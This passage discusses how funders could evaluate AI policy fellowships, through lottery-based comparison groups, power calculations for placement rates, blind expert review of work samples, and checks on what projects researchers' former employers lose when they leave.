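A fellowship could create a fair comparison group by ranking its applicants, admitting the strongest, and choosing among the borderline ones by lottery. Those who lose the lottery should resemble those who win it, so later differences between them would mostly be due to the fellowship.

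Small programmes could detect only large effects. If 90% of the winners and 60% of the losers stayed in policy, a programme would need about 30 people in each group for roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates were 90% and 80%, it would need about 200 in each group for the same chance, far more fellows than Horizon had placed in total by early 2026. Several programmes would therefore have to pool their results, which new ones could plan for from the start. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) listed two new programmes in November, a paid fellowship for senior security professionals and an intensive programme for technical people moving into policy.

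Funders would also need a way to judge the work itself. Hosts could remove the names from samples of memos and draft rules and ask experienced officials which were accurate and usable. If ML researchers, security engineers and lawyers in similar jobs had written the samples, the results might show whether ML training helps and on which subjects. Confidentiality would limit what some hosts could share, but think tanks already publish much of their work.

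Finally, funders could compare the new job with the work the researcher left. At present, the fellowship's placement rate rises even when an alignment researcher abandons an important project for a job that a lawyer would have done just as well. A year after the researcher leaves, a funder could ask the old employer whether it has found a replacement and which projects it has dropped.
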